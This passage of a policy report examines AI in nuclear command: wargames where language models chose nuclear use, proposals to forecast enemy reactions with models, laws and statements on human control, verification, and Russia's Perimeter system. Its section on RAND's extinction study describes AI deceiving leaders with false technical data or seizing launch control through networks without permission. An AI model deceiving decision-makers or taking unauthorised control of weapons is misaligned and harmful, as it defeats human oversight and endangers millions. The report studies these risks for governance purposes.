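For anyone considering using a model's advice in a crisis, the inconsistency is more worrying than the 95% figure. A buyer might approve GPT-5.2 because it was cautious in long, open-ended games, then get very different advice under a real deadline. Jensen and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on answers that change when someone repeats the question. They add that a consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model in their crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

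Despite these results, Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use models to study how an enemy might react. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that no computer should decide to use nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, planners ask a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68% chance of conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input among several.

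A model's list of possible responses could be useful even if its percentages are worthless, because it may include something the planners overlooked. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes using models in roughly this way to explore limited nuclear war. The results suggested that nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but don't threaten a country's existence, and tabletop exercises led to similar conclusions. The agreement is encouraging, although it isn't an independent check if the same person designed both.

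The percentages are much harder to defend. The models in Payne's games also had to predict their opponents, which were other models rather than Chinese leaders. The forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move between 51% and 66% of the time, but 50 points covers about half the range of conventional options. In 6% to 11% of forecasts, the opponent's move was at least 200 points higher than the model had predicted. Some of the worst misses came just before a nuclear attack, when a model had dismissed its opponent's threats as bluffs.

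A model's forecast for China might also depend on how much weight it gave official statements. In a small follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that relied on this promise might underestimate the chance of a strike on Guam, and planners might go ahead with an attack that started a nuclear war. An estimate that was too high could persuade them that war was coming anyway and that they should strike first.

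Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. Researchers could test part of this by asking models and experts to forecast the next moves in real conventional crises. The crises would have to be new, because models can repeat history without reasoning about it. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A model that beat the experts would be worth using in conventional planning, but there would still be no real cases against which to check its forecasts of nuclear use.

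## What do laws and international statements forbid?

No treaty limits AI in nuclear command. Several governments have promised to keep people in control, and the United States has one statute on the subject, but neither the promises nor the statute sets a penalty for violations. The 2022 American policy could cover the systems that warn of an attack, while the statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

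### "Informing and executing"

The American promise grew out of a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission recommended restrictions on using AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks the promise slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had more important things to argue about.

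The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because this is executive branch policy, a later president can drop it without asking Congress. The policy sets no penalty for officials who ignore it.

The word "informing" extends the review's promise, like Cotton's later version, to early warning, and therefore to a classifier that identifies incoming missiles. The review allows such a classifier if a person is in the loop, but it is unclear what that person must do. If the software flags a missile and an officer then grades the threat, someone has approved the warning. But the software also discards a great many signals that it classifies as sunlight or aircraft, and nobody approves those decisions or could check them all. An officer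 who sees only the software's conclusion might satisfy the wording, although Lin considers that arrangement too weak.

A program that schedules submarine refits is a much easier case, because a refit date is hardly critical to a president's decision and planners approve the schedule anyway. The promise might matter if the program's records went straight into the list of weapons available for a strike, because an error there could affect the president's options.

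Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. As Shanahan notes, the paper doesn't mention AI. The three governments promise to maintain "human control and involvement" in the same "informing and executing" actions. Leaving AI out may be a strength, since experts disagree about whether rule-based software counts as AI, and a promise about human control applies either way. But "involvement" could be easier to satisfy than a requirement that a person approve each action, and the paper has no means of enforcement.

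The United States then tried to get wider support. An early draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included a nearly identical sentence as a best practice. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so a government can endorse it without promising anything about nuclear command.

### The bill that didn't pass

In 2023, three Democrats and one Republican in Congress proposed turning part of this policy into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have banned federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or choosing or attacking targets for a launch, with autonomous weapons that aren't under "meaningful human control." Congress never passed it.

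A spending ban is easier to enforce than a promise because auditors can trace spending. But the bill covered fewer systems than the 2022 policy. The Pentagon could have bought both a scheduling tool and a classifier that reports to an officer, since neither is a weapon, but it could not have paid to connect the classifier directly to the missiles.

### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked towards this for a couple of years. Vaddi, the former arms control official, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting was a success, but that he wouldn't call it an agreement. The statement isn't legally binding, and it has no definitions or procedure for settling disputes.

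The sentence leaves out both "informing" and "executing". China or the United States could let a classifier grade missile warnings with no officer checking it, and could replace the launch crews with software, without breaking this promise, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Scheduling is even further outside its scope.

It is also unclear which decisions count. McGuire insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons in a war. After that, he expects leaders to delegate and thinks AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. If "the decision" means only the first one, the Lima statement would allow AI to make later decisions about nuclear use. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system in advance might also claim to have made the decision personally.

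The statement also doesn't cover weapons that steer themselves after a human orders their launch. American officials have long worried about accidents with Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo. McGuire would probably support a separate ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because their military value may be small.

### "Should not compromise"

Congress passed its only law specifically about AI and nuclear command a month after the Lima meeting. It is one section of the annual defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion without legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI for protecting communications and warning networks, making strike planning more efficient and modelling how weapons work, but urges particular care.

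Congress then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways that AI might do so: by affecting how the weapons work, by affecting the checks that show an order is genuine, or by weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision.

A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key. Failing to press a stop button doesn't count, so a program that launches after 60 seconds unless somebody objects would violate the policy. The principle also appears to protect the role of launch crews, which the Lima statement does not address. But it applies to the "execution" of presidential decisions, so it assumes that a president has made one.

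*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, presents the section as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. That is too strong for a provision that relies on the word "should". Encode also reads the section as allowing AI in early warning. The text supports this only indirectly, because Congress praises AI for helping to keep intruders out of warning networks but doesn't mention using it to identify missiles. Nothing in the section forbids an attack classifier, though. Even a classifier that fed satellite and radar data into a single model might not violate the policy, since the accuracy of warnings isn't among the three concerns that Congress named.

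### What a statement of policy can do

Section 1638 gives no official a specific duty, withholds no money, and requires no report to Congress. If the Pentagon bought a system that sent the president missile warnings no officer had reviewed, a senator could bring up the section at a hearing, and a Pentagon lawyer could cite it in a memo opposing the purchase. A judge might use it to interpret an unclear passage in another law, but would be very unlikely to order the system's removal because of it. To stop the purchase, Congress would have to pass something stronger, such as a ban on spending.

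A clear statutory ban could also give an officer much stronger grounds to refuse an order to connect an AI system to the missiles, because the order would be unlawful. A president might reply that Congress can't tell the commander in chief how to run the nuclear forces, and the courts have never settled how much control Congress has over those forces.

### "May not"

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase "a nuclear weapon" suggests that the ban would cover every launch, not only the first in a war.

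Much of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under their version, the defense secretary "may not" use AI for the decision to launch unless another statute allows it. The rule would bind the secretary and not the president, but it would still make it harder for a president to hand the decision to AI, because doing so would require the Pentagon's computers and missiles.

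A more serious difficulty is the phrase "for the decision", because it is unclear whether that covers software that recommends a strike when a president then decides. The natural reading is that the ban stops AI from making the decision but not from contributing to it. A cautious lawyer might disagree, and the answer could determine whether STRATCOM may build the tool that Cotton wanted for preparing options. An attack classifier is one step further from the decision, so the ban is less likely to cover it.

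The Coons-Reed bill would also require the Pentagon to review autonomous weapons and AI before developing them and again before using them. Reviewers would check how a system performs under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and whether someone monitors its data for changes. This is close to what an attack classifier needs, but the bill exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". The exemption is sensible for AI that schedules refits, but it would probably cover the classifier too, even though the classifier's mistakes could be far worse than those of most weapons. The drafting is confusing because another clause puts AI in a higher risk category if its failure would severely affect a mission. The exemption doesn't apply to the ban on launch decisions.

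Each approval would last three years and would also cover "substantially similar" versions. For software that changes every few weeks, the definition of "similar" would matter a great deal. The committee would give much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's draft also proposes a central record of failures and near misses, which is more promising because it could supply some of the evidence about rare errors that testing can't.

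A stricter U.S. Senate bill, Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would treat any use of AI relating to nuclear command as high-consequence. That would certainly include the classifier, and perhaps a scheduling tool if its work counted as part of nuclear command. Gillibrand also proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. The ban might have stopped planners from using optimisation software to match weapons to targets.

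The table shows how the main texts apply to the two tools, and to software that would replace launch crews by sending a president's order straight to the missiles. Several of the answers are judgements, because no court or official has tested the wording of the texts.

| Text | Legal force | Refit scheduling tool | Classifier that reports to officers | Software in place of launch crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
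| US review, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | Allowed | Allowed with a person in the loop | Against the policy |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Political promise | Allowed | Allowed with human involvement | Probably breaks the promise |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | None, never passed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed if a person chose the targets and timing |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Political promise | Allowed | Allowed, even with no officer checking | Allowed |
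| Section 1638, 2024 | Statement of policy in a statute | Allowed | Allowed | Probably against the policy |
| Senate committee's ban, 2026 | Binding if enacted | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if the president gave the order |

### Where things stood in December 2026

The Senate committee's ban was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the defence bill in June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text for the House, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, followed on 8 December. The ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that both chambers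 pass and the president signs.

The clearest renewal of the 2022 promise under the current Trump administration came from General Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, rather than from the White House. In his March 2025 testimony, two months after Trump returned to office, Cotton repeated the pledge about "informing and executing" and told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His testimony is good evidence that STRATCOM still followed the policy but weaker evidence of what the president wants, and Cotton no longer leads STRATCOM. The Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy, still under way in August 2026, could repeat the 2022 sentence, narrow it or leave it out.

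Russia took part in neither the three-country paper nor the Lima statement. Its published nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the Russian president, which seems to rule out letting a machine decide. But the policy doesn't mention AI or commit Russia to having people check warnings. Russia's position on AI is therefore the least clear among the five long-established nuclear powers.

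In late 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command urged countries to keep humans in control. The resolution isn't binding, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Three of the four had already made a similar promise, so their votes don't show that they want to automate launches. The votes suggest that they would rather set their own rules than accept ones written by countries without nuclear weapons.

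### How could anyone check?

None of these promises includes a way for one country to check that another is keeping it. Older arms control treaties limited things that are large and hard to hide. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can count the warheads on a missile. But a launch computer looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person to approve a launch, and a technician could change that software in minutes.

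One possible check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Inspectors could examine a program, record its hash, and later confirm that a launch centre was running the same program. This would work only on computers they could reach, not on one hidden elsewhere. They would also have to understand the program they examined, which is especially hard with machine learning.

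Inspecting only some sites makes cheating easier. Suppose inspectors visited five of the 45 American launch control centres each year, chosen at random. If one centre had forbidden software, they would have only an 11% chance of visiting it that year. If all 45 had it, they could find it on any visit, unless the crews restored the old software before the inspectors arrived.

Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle. Vaddi points out that putting the Lima statement into practice would require each side to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret. They have good reason to, because an inspector who studied a warning classifier closely enough to confirm that people remained in control might also learn how to fool it.

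Inspectors could look at equipment and procedures instead of code. For example, a country could show that its warning computers have no connection to its launch equipment, and that a missile can't leave its silo until two people turn their keys. Physical barriers like these take longer to change than software, and a country could show them without revealing how its warning system works. But there could still be a hidden connection, and a demonstration at one site wouldn't show that other sites work the same way.

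Even a perfect inspection of this kind could show only that a person has to act, not whether that person had any information apart from an AI's recommendation. Biden and Xi's narrow promise is therefore easier to check than the broader American one, but the American one addresses more of the danger.

Most current proposals aim to build confidence, which is less demanding than verification. Shanahan wants leaders to state publicly that humans will oversee every part of nuclear use, and wants officials and outside experts from different countries to discuss the details. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the general principle into working safeguards. Talks could at least establish what each government means by "human control", which the Lima statement leaves open.

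Shanahan warns that merely appearing to reduce human oversight could alarm an opponent, which gives governments that do keep people in charge a reason to cooperate. But a government secretly automating its forces would also have strong reason to say that people remained in charge. Even without an agreement, the United States would be safer from its own false alarms if people checked its warnings, whatever Russia and China did.

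## Why is AI launch authority judged unlikely?

Specialists widely expect governments to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Giving that decision to an AI would save a few minutes at most, and leaders would lose a power they value highly. This reasoning is strong for the United States and probably for China. It is weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders or its weapons at the start of a war, and it hardly applies to AI that influences the decision without formally making it.

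In the June 2026 AI Frontiers essay, Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, makes the fullest recent case that no government is likely to give machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons, now or in the future. Some of his reasons would still hold if AI improved greatly, but others might not.

### Power that leaders want to keep

Singer first argues that politicians are too self-confident to give an AI launch authority. Elected leaders wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one decide whether to start a nuclear war. He thinks Biden and Xi easily agreed on human control because neither would ever have considered anything else.

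He expects authoritarian leaders to be even more protective of launch authority, and China formally reserves it for one person. Under the "chairman responsibility system", as AI Frontiers describes it, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, can order the use of nuclear weapons. The chairman is currently Xi Jinping, who is also general secretary of the Communist Party. Singer adds that China wants military AI to help Beijing control operations more closely, and software that launched missiles on its own would defeat that purpose.

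The chairman system gives the chairman the power, but it doesn't forbid him from relying on AI. China's public position has also become vaguer. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, a 2025 Chinese white paper returned to an older phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems". A year earlier, the statement with Biden had referred specifically to nuclear weapons. The change may mean little, but the argument that China is unlikely to give AI launch authority now depends mostly on how Xi governs.

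American history offers some evidence against Singer's argument. Cold War presidents gave military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, partly because a Soviet attack might have killed the president or cut off communications. Leaders evidently will share this power if they think they could otherwise lose the ability to retaliate. Giving it to an AI would be a much bigger step than giving it to officers, whom presidents could question and dismiss, but a leader who trusted software more than officers might disagree.

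### Would voters object?

Singer also expects a public outcry. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". He thinks a leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to carry out the plan.

The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns information in general and leaves out anyone who would trust AI often but not almost always. A poll about nuclear launch would probably still find overwhelming opposition, but attitudes can change as people get used to a technology. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said he would already choose a driverless Waymo taxi over an average human driver "10 times out of 10".

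A bigger problem is that voters can't punish a decision they don't know about. Eisenhower's advance permission stayed secret for decades. A modern government could classify the details of an automatic system and publicly describe it as a backup. Public opinion would probably stop an American president from openly proposing AI launch authority. But it offers much less protection against a secret emergency measure, and even less in countries without free elections.

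### What speed would buy

Armed forces mainly want AI for work they can't do fast enough. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers. They also had to find hidden missiles and drones, attack them before they moved, and check whether the attacks worked. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. Singer compares the conventional task to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and the nuclear one to setting fire to a haystack in a field.

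Some nuclear targets do move, however. Vaddi, the former arms control official, gave ChinaTalk the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest. If the intelligence was out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying the launcher. Faster AI would help to locate it, which is a reason to use AI for targeting. But the software could pass the location to a person who then approved the strike, so the example is not a reason to give AI launch authority.

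The time saved by replacing the president with an AI would matter only if a country wanted to launch its missiles before incoming warheads landed. In Blair's timetable, the president decides at about minute 17, and the last silo missiles leave at minute 27, just as Russian warheads begin to land. An AI that decided at minute 10 could have every missile out of its silo by minute 20. If the attack came from a submarine near the coast, with a flight time of perhaps 15 minutes, the human process would probably be too slow to save any of the silo missiles.

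So speed has some benefit. But ground radars only begin to detect the missiles at around minute 10, so the AI would often decide on satellite data alone. The country would save seven minutes by giving up its best protection against false alarms.

McGuire, the former White House official, thinks removing people from the decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". He told ChinaTalk that the downside of leaving the first decision to the president is "a very stressful few minutes", and that the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders.

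The benefit is small largely because American submarines at sea could still retaliate after the silo missiles were destroyed. This argument fails if an enemy can find the submarines, and AI could make that easier by picking faint signals out of noisy data. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this and doubts the United States can count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi thinks reliable detection is not close, but he believes even a 10% increase in the risk could change how the country deploys its nuclear forces.

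*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes numerous Chinese military requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. A country that feared for its submarines would have less reason to wait before launching, but it would still have better options than automatic launch, such as making the submarines quieter, keeping more of them at sea or using AI to hide them.

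Singer also warns that hypersonic gliders could cut the time for a nuclear decision to less than ten minutes. This is a danger for human judgement, as he says, but a shorter deadline also makes a faster machine more attractive. His claim that nuclear forces gain little from speed is therefore most convincing for countries that don't plan to launch on warning.

### Several people, one order

A launch also requires several people in separate places. Vaddi says nuclear-armed countries have worked hard to avoid relying on a single person refusing to turn a key.

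This arrangement is a serious obstacle to an AI that tries to launch weapons without permission, but it does much less to stop a government from giving an AI launch authority. Crews can check that a code is genuine, but they can't tell whether a human decided to send it. A government could give an AI system the means to issue valid orders and leave every launch crew in place. The crews would then be confirming that the order was genuine, which is not the same as a human approving the strike.

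Even crews who objected might not be able to stop it. Because two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles, at least four must refuse to prevent a launch. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the launch would be:

5 × 0.5^5 + 0.5^5 ≈ 0.19

The missiles would launch the other 81% of the time. In reality, the crews might all refuse an order they knew came from an AI, but the message wouldn't have to include that information.

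### An AI that acts without permission

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, considered both deliberate delegation and unauthorised AI control in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked whether AI could kill every human. This main question was much narrower than whether AI could start a nuclear war.

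For the nuclear part, the team assumed that an AI had somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that this would be cataclysmic but that some people would probably survive. Humans are spread too widely for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

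That supposition leaves open how the AI would get control. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report, RAND examined three ways that AI could lead to nuclear use:

- A government deliberately puts AI into the decision chain, which RAND treats as a near-term possibility.
- AI deceives the people who decide, either with political messages or with false technical data.
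- AI takes control without permission, probably through computer networks at a time when nuclear safeguards are weak.

RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That conclusion doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war that kills billions of people, and it isn't a prediction about whether governments will delegate launch authority.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It says RAND's report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and that the only reason the report doesn't call them existential is that a single nuclear winter (a long global cooling caused by smoke) probably wouldn't kill everyone. If this is right, keeping formal authority with humans addresses only the risk that worried RAND least.

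Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep working after society collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. Starting a nuclear war would require less, because the AI wouldn't have to survive afterwards and, if it could deceive a president, wouldn't need control of the launchers.

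### If AI became better than people

Singer argues on technical grounds that an AI would have to be better than people at nuclear decisions and extremely hard for an enemy to manipulate, but it would have no nuclear wars to learn from. Lin adds that people generally can't understand how advanced machine learning systems work, so a president would struggle to tell whether one had reached its answer for a good reason.

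People were arguing about this before language models became common. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017 to consider the period up to 2040, and divides expert opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought AI capable of upsetting the nuclear balance would be too hard to build. "Alarmists" thought such AI might be possible but should be kept out of every aspect of nuclear war. "Subversionists" concentrated on how an enemy could trick the AI.

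Geist and Lohn thought an AI could plausibly advise leaders on some questions of escalation by 2040. Language models can already produce such advice, though unreliably, so the complacent view looks much weaker now. The worry that AI could be tricked has held up better, because a more capable system isn't necessarily harder to deceive. But the study gives little guidance about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything. Geist and Lohn set it aside as having limited relevance because it would make the world unrecognisable and "either save or destroy humanity".

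Schneider suggested to Vaddi that in five or ten years AI would do much intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Vaddi thought that was probably right, but replied that using nuclear weapons is still a political decision, in which a president has to judge how people at home and abroad will react. He also pointed out that the United States could long ago have fed a war plan into a computer and let it decide, without AI.

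The argument from legitimacy is stronger than the technical one because it applies even if AI is good at the job. Many generals and scholars probably understand nuclear strategy better than the president does, but nobody proposes giving the best of them launch authority. Americans accept the president's authority because they elected the president. They might accept AI launch authority if they came to see AI as a legitimate decision-maker, but that would take a much larger shift in attitude than trusting it to drive a taxi.

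Requiring human approval can also make mistaken launches rarer even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the human. In this invented example, the AI is ten times more reliable than the president, and their errors are independent:

| Who must approve a launch | Chance of launching in a false alarm | Chance of not launching in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| AI alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
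| Both | 1 in 100,000 | 11% |

Requiring both a human and the AI to approve a launch makes a mistaken launch 100 times less likely than leaving the decision to the AI. It also raises the chance of not launching in a real attack. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can accept that risk because it can retaliate later. A country that would lose its whole arsenal might prefer to leave the decision to the AI, with its 1% error rate.

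The benefit also depends on the president thinking independently of the AI. If the president accepted half of the AI's mistaken recommendations to launch, having a president decide would only halve the chance of a mistaken launch compared with the AI alone, to 1 in 2,000.

### Nine thousand Chinese requests

Singer also points to what China's military has been trying to buy. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the military issued to companies in 2023 and 2024. According to AI Frontiers, none was for using AI in nuclear decisions.

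The study's summary doesn't discuss nuclear decisions, but it does describe requests for AI to support strategic decisions, including tools that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tensions. According to the researchers, China's military sees decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. This suggests interest in AI advice at high levels, but nothing in the summary shows a wish to let AI launch missiles.

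The absence of nuclear requests is weak evidence because a secret programme would probably not appear in this collection, which contains no classified documents. The requests were aimed especially at companies that had not worked with the military before. Most involved small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. The researchers also found no requests for major weapons systems, although China is obviously building them. A nuclear launch system would probably go to a trusted state-owned company under a secret contract.

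The researchers used keywords and language models to pick out the AI-related requests, then read a large subset themselves. This method could also have missed a nuclear project if the request described only an ordinary-sounding component, such as software for combining data. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind this research, analysed 343 AI contracts from 2020 and noted that China's military closely guards its technical capabilities.

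By Bayes' rule, the missing requests should change an analyst's estimate very little. If the analyst starts with a 5% chance that China has a secret programme to give AI launch authority, and such a programme had a 2% chance of producing a recognisable public request, finding none would lower the estimate only to 4.9%. If the chance of producing one were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 2.6%. Collecting another 9,000 requests of the same kind would hardly help, because a secret contract wouldn't be among them.

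Evidence about American intentions is somewhat better, since officials regularly answer questions in public. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said the department was not considering any policy that would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A spokesperson could be wrong or misleading, but a false statement would be politically damaging if Congress found out.

### Nine countries, nine systems

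Singer's prediction covers every government, but the arguments behind it don't apply equally to all nine nuclear-armed countries. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), reporting on a workshop of 50 specialists at Stanford, stress that national command systems differ in their technology, governance and culture. There are no common standards for how well such systems should perform.

The case fits Britain and France well, since both have elected leaders and missile submarines. Kim Jong Un guards power closely, but North Korea has no comparable submarine fleet and its voters can't remove him. Pakistan may have less than a minute to assess some Indian missiles, though it might respond by delegating to commanders instead of machines. Russia has submarines and a powerful president, but McGuire thinks distrust of its own forces gives it a reason to automate that the United States lacks.

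*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that recent assurances about human control settle the matter for all nuclear powers. It warns that a race to develop AI could speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI to gain advantages over each other. Exploring AI for maintenance or early warning is very different from giving it launch authority, but it would give these countries more of the technology needed to do so.

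A small chance for each country can add up. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance of giving an AI launch authority over the next decade, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 0.09

The 1% is only an illustration, and the decisions wouldn't be independent, because one country's move could frighten or reassure the others. But someone who is 99% confident that each government will keep launch authority with humans should be less confident that all of them will.

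### Influence without authority

Singer also claims that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true when they know the advice comes from an AI and disagree with it. But experiments on automation bias, and the false report about the Chinese ship, show that people can accept an AI's output without noticing how much they depend on it.

A president's self-confidence offers little protection against AI influence. A president who would angrily refuse to let a machine decide may readily accept a briefing based on its analysis, because choosing from the briefing still feels like exercising power. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions.

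According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), governments broadly agree that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions but have yet to define which actions require human oversight. Even if an AI identified an attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and wrote all the options, requiring a president's approval would keep formal launch authority with a human.

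The arguments also apply mainly to the first use of nuclear weapons in a war, not to the later decisions that McGuire expects leaders to delegate. By then the president might be dead, voters couldn't intervene, and submarines might be running out of missiles.

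## What could lead a state to automate retaliation anyway?

A government might automate nuclear retaliation because it fears that a surprise attack will kill everyone who could order a launch. If only one person can give that order, an enemy may hope to escape retaliation by killing that person. The Soviet Union built a system to deal with the risk of losing its leaders in an attack, but kept people in it. A government might also put a machine in charge to make its threats more believable, though this idea has been tested only in surveys.

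Russia's leaders might worry that an attack could prevent them from ordering retaliation. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can send the code permitting nuclear use. Under the normal procedure, command posts must receive the code from at least two of the three. An attack that killed any two of them could therefore block this procedure until successors took over their briefcases.

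### How Perimeter works

The Soviet solution was a backup system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer who helped build it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises his account, and *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page based on a 2009 article in Wired, gives more detail:

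1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detects one, it checks for a working link to the General Staff. If the link works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
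4. If the link is dead, the system passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

The people in the bunker can then launch command missiles, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Podvig (2026) adds in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that surviving silo missiles would launch automatically when they receive the order. So a human gives the order, but the launch crews can't refuse it.

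Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, describes the first step differently. In his account, the leadership issues a "preliminary command", normally only after the early-warning system has detected an attack. This allows reserve command posts to order a launch themselves if they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmed an attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions. The difference matters for safety because a system that officials switch on at the start of a crisis might stay on for weeks, while one they activate after a missile warning might be on for less than an hour.

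Perimeter may make a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who trust that somebody will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. According to Podvig, Soviet forces had planned since the early 1970s mainly to absorb an attack before retaliating. He considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear weapons.

The officers in the bunker are still an important safeguard, because the sensors can't identify who caused an explosion. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow while the system was on, the sensors would correctly detect the explosion, and the link to the General Staff might go dead. If it did, an automatic circuit would launch, but an officer might wait because there had been only one explosion.

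Podvig doubts that the officer makes much difference. If the instructions are to turn a key when a red light comes on, he asks, does it matter whether a person or a wire does it? It wouldn't if the officer always obeyed the light, but Podvig also gives an example of people using their judgement. The Soviet missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

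### Has Russia removed the officers?

Soviet planners considered an early design without the officers, in which the command missiles would launch automatically unless somebody sent a stop order within a set time. They dropped it because they might have been unable to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). A 1985 Communist Party document discusses a fully automatic system that leaders could switch on in a crisis, and says the idea was getting too little attention.

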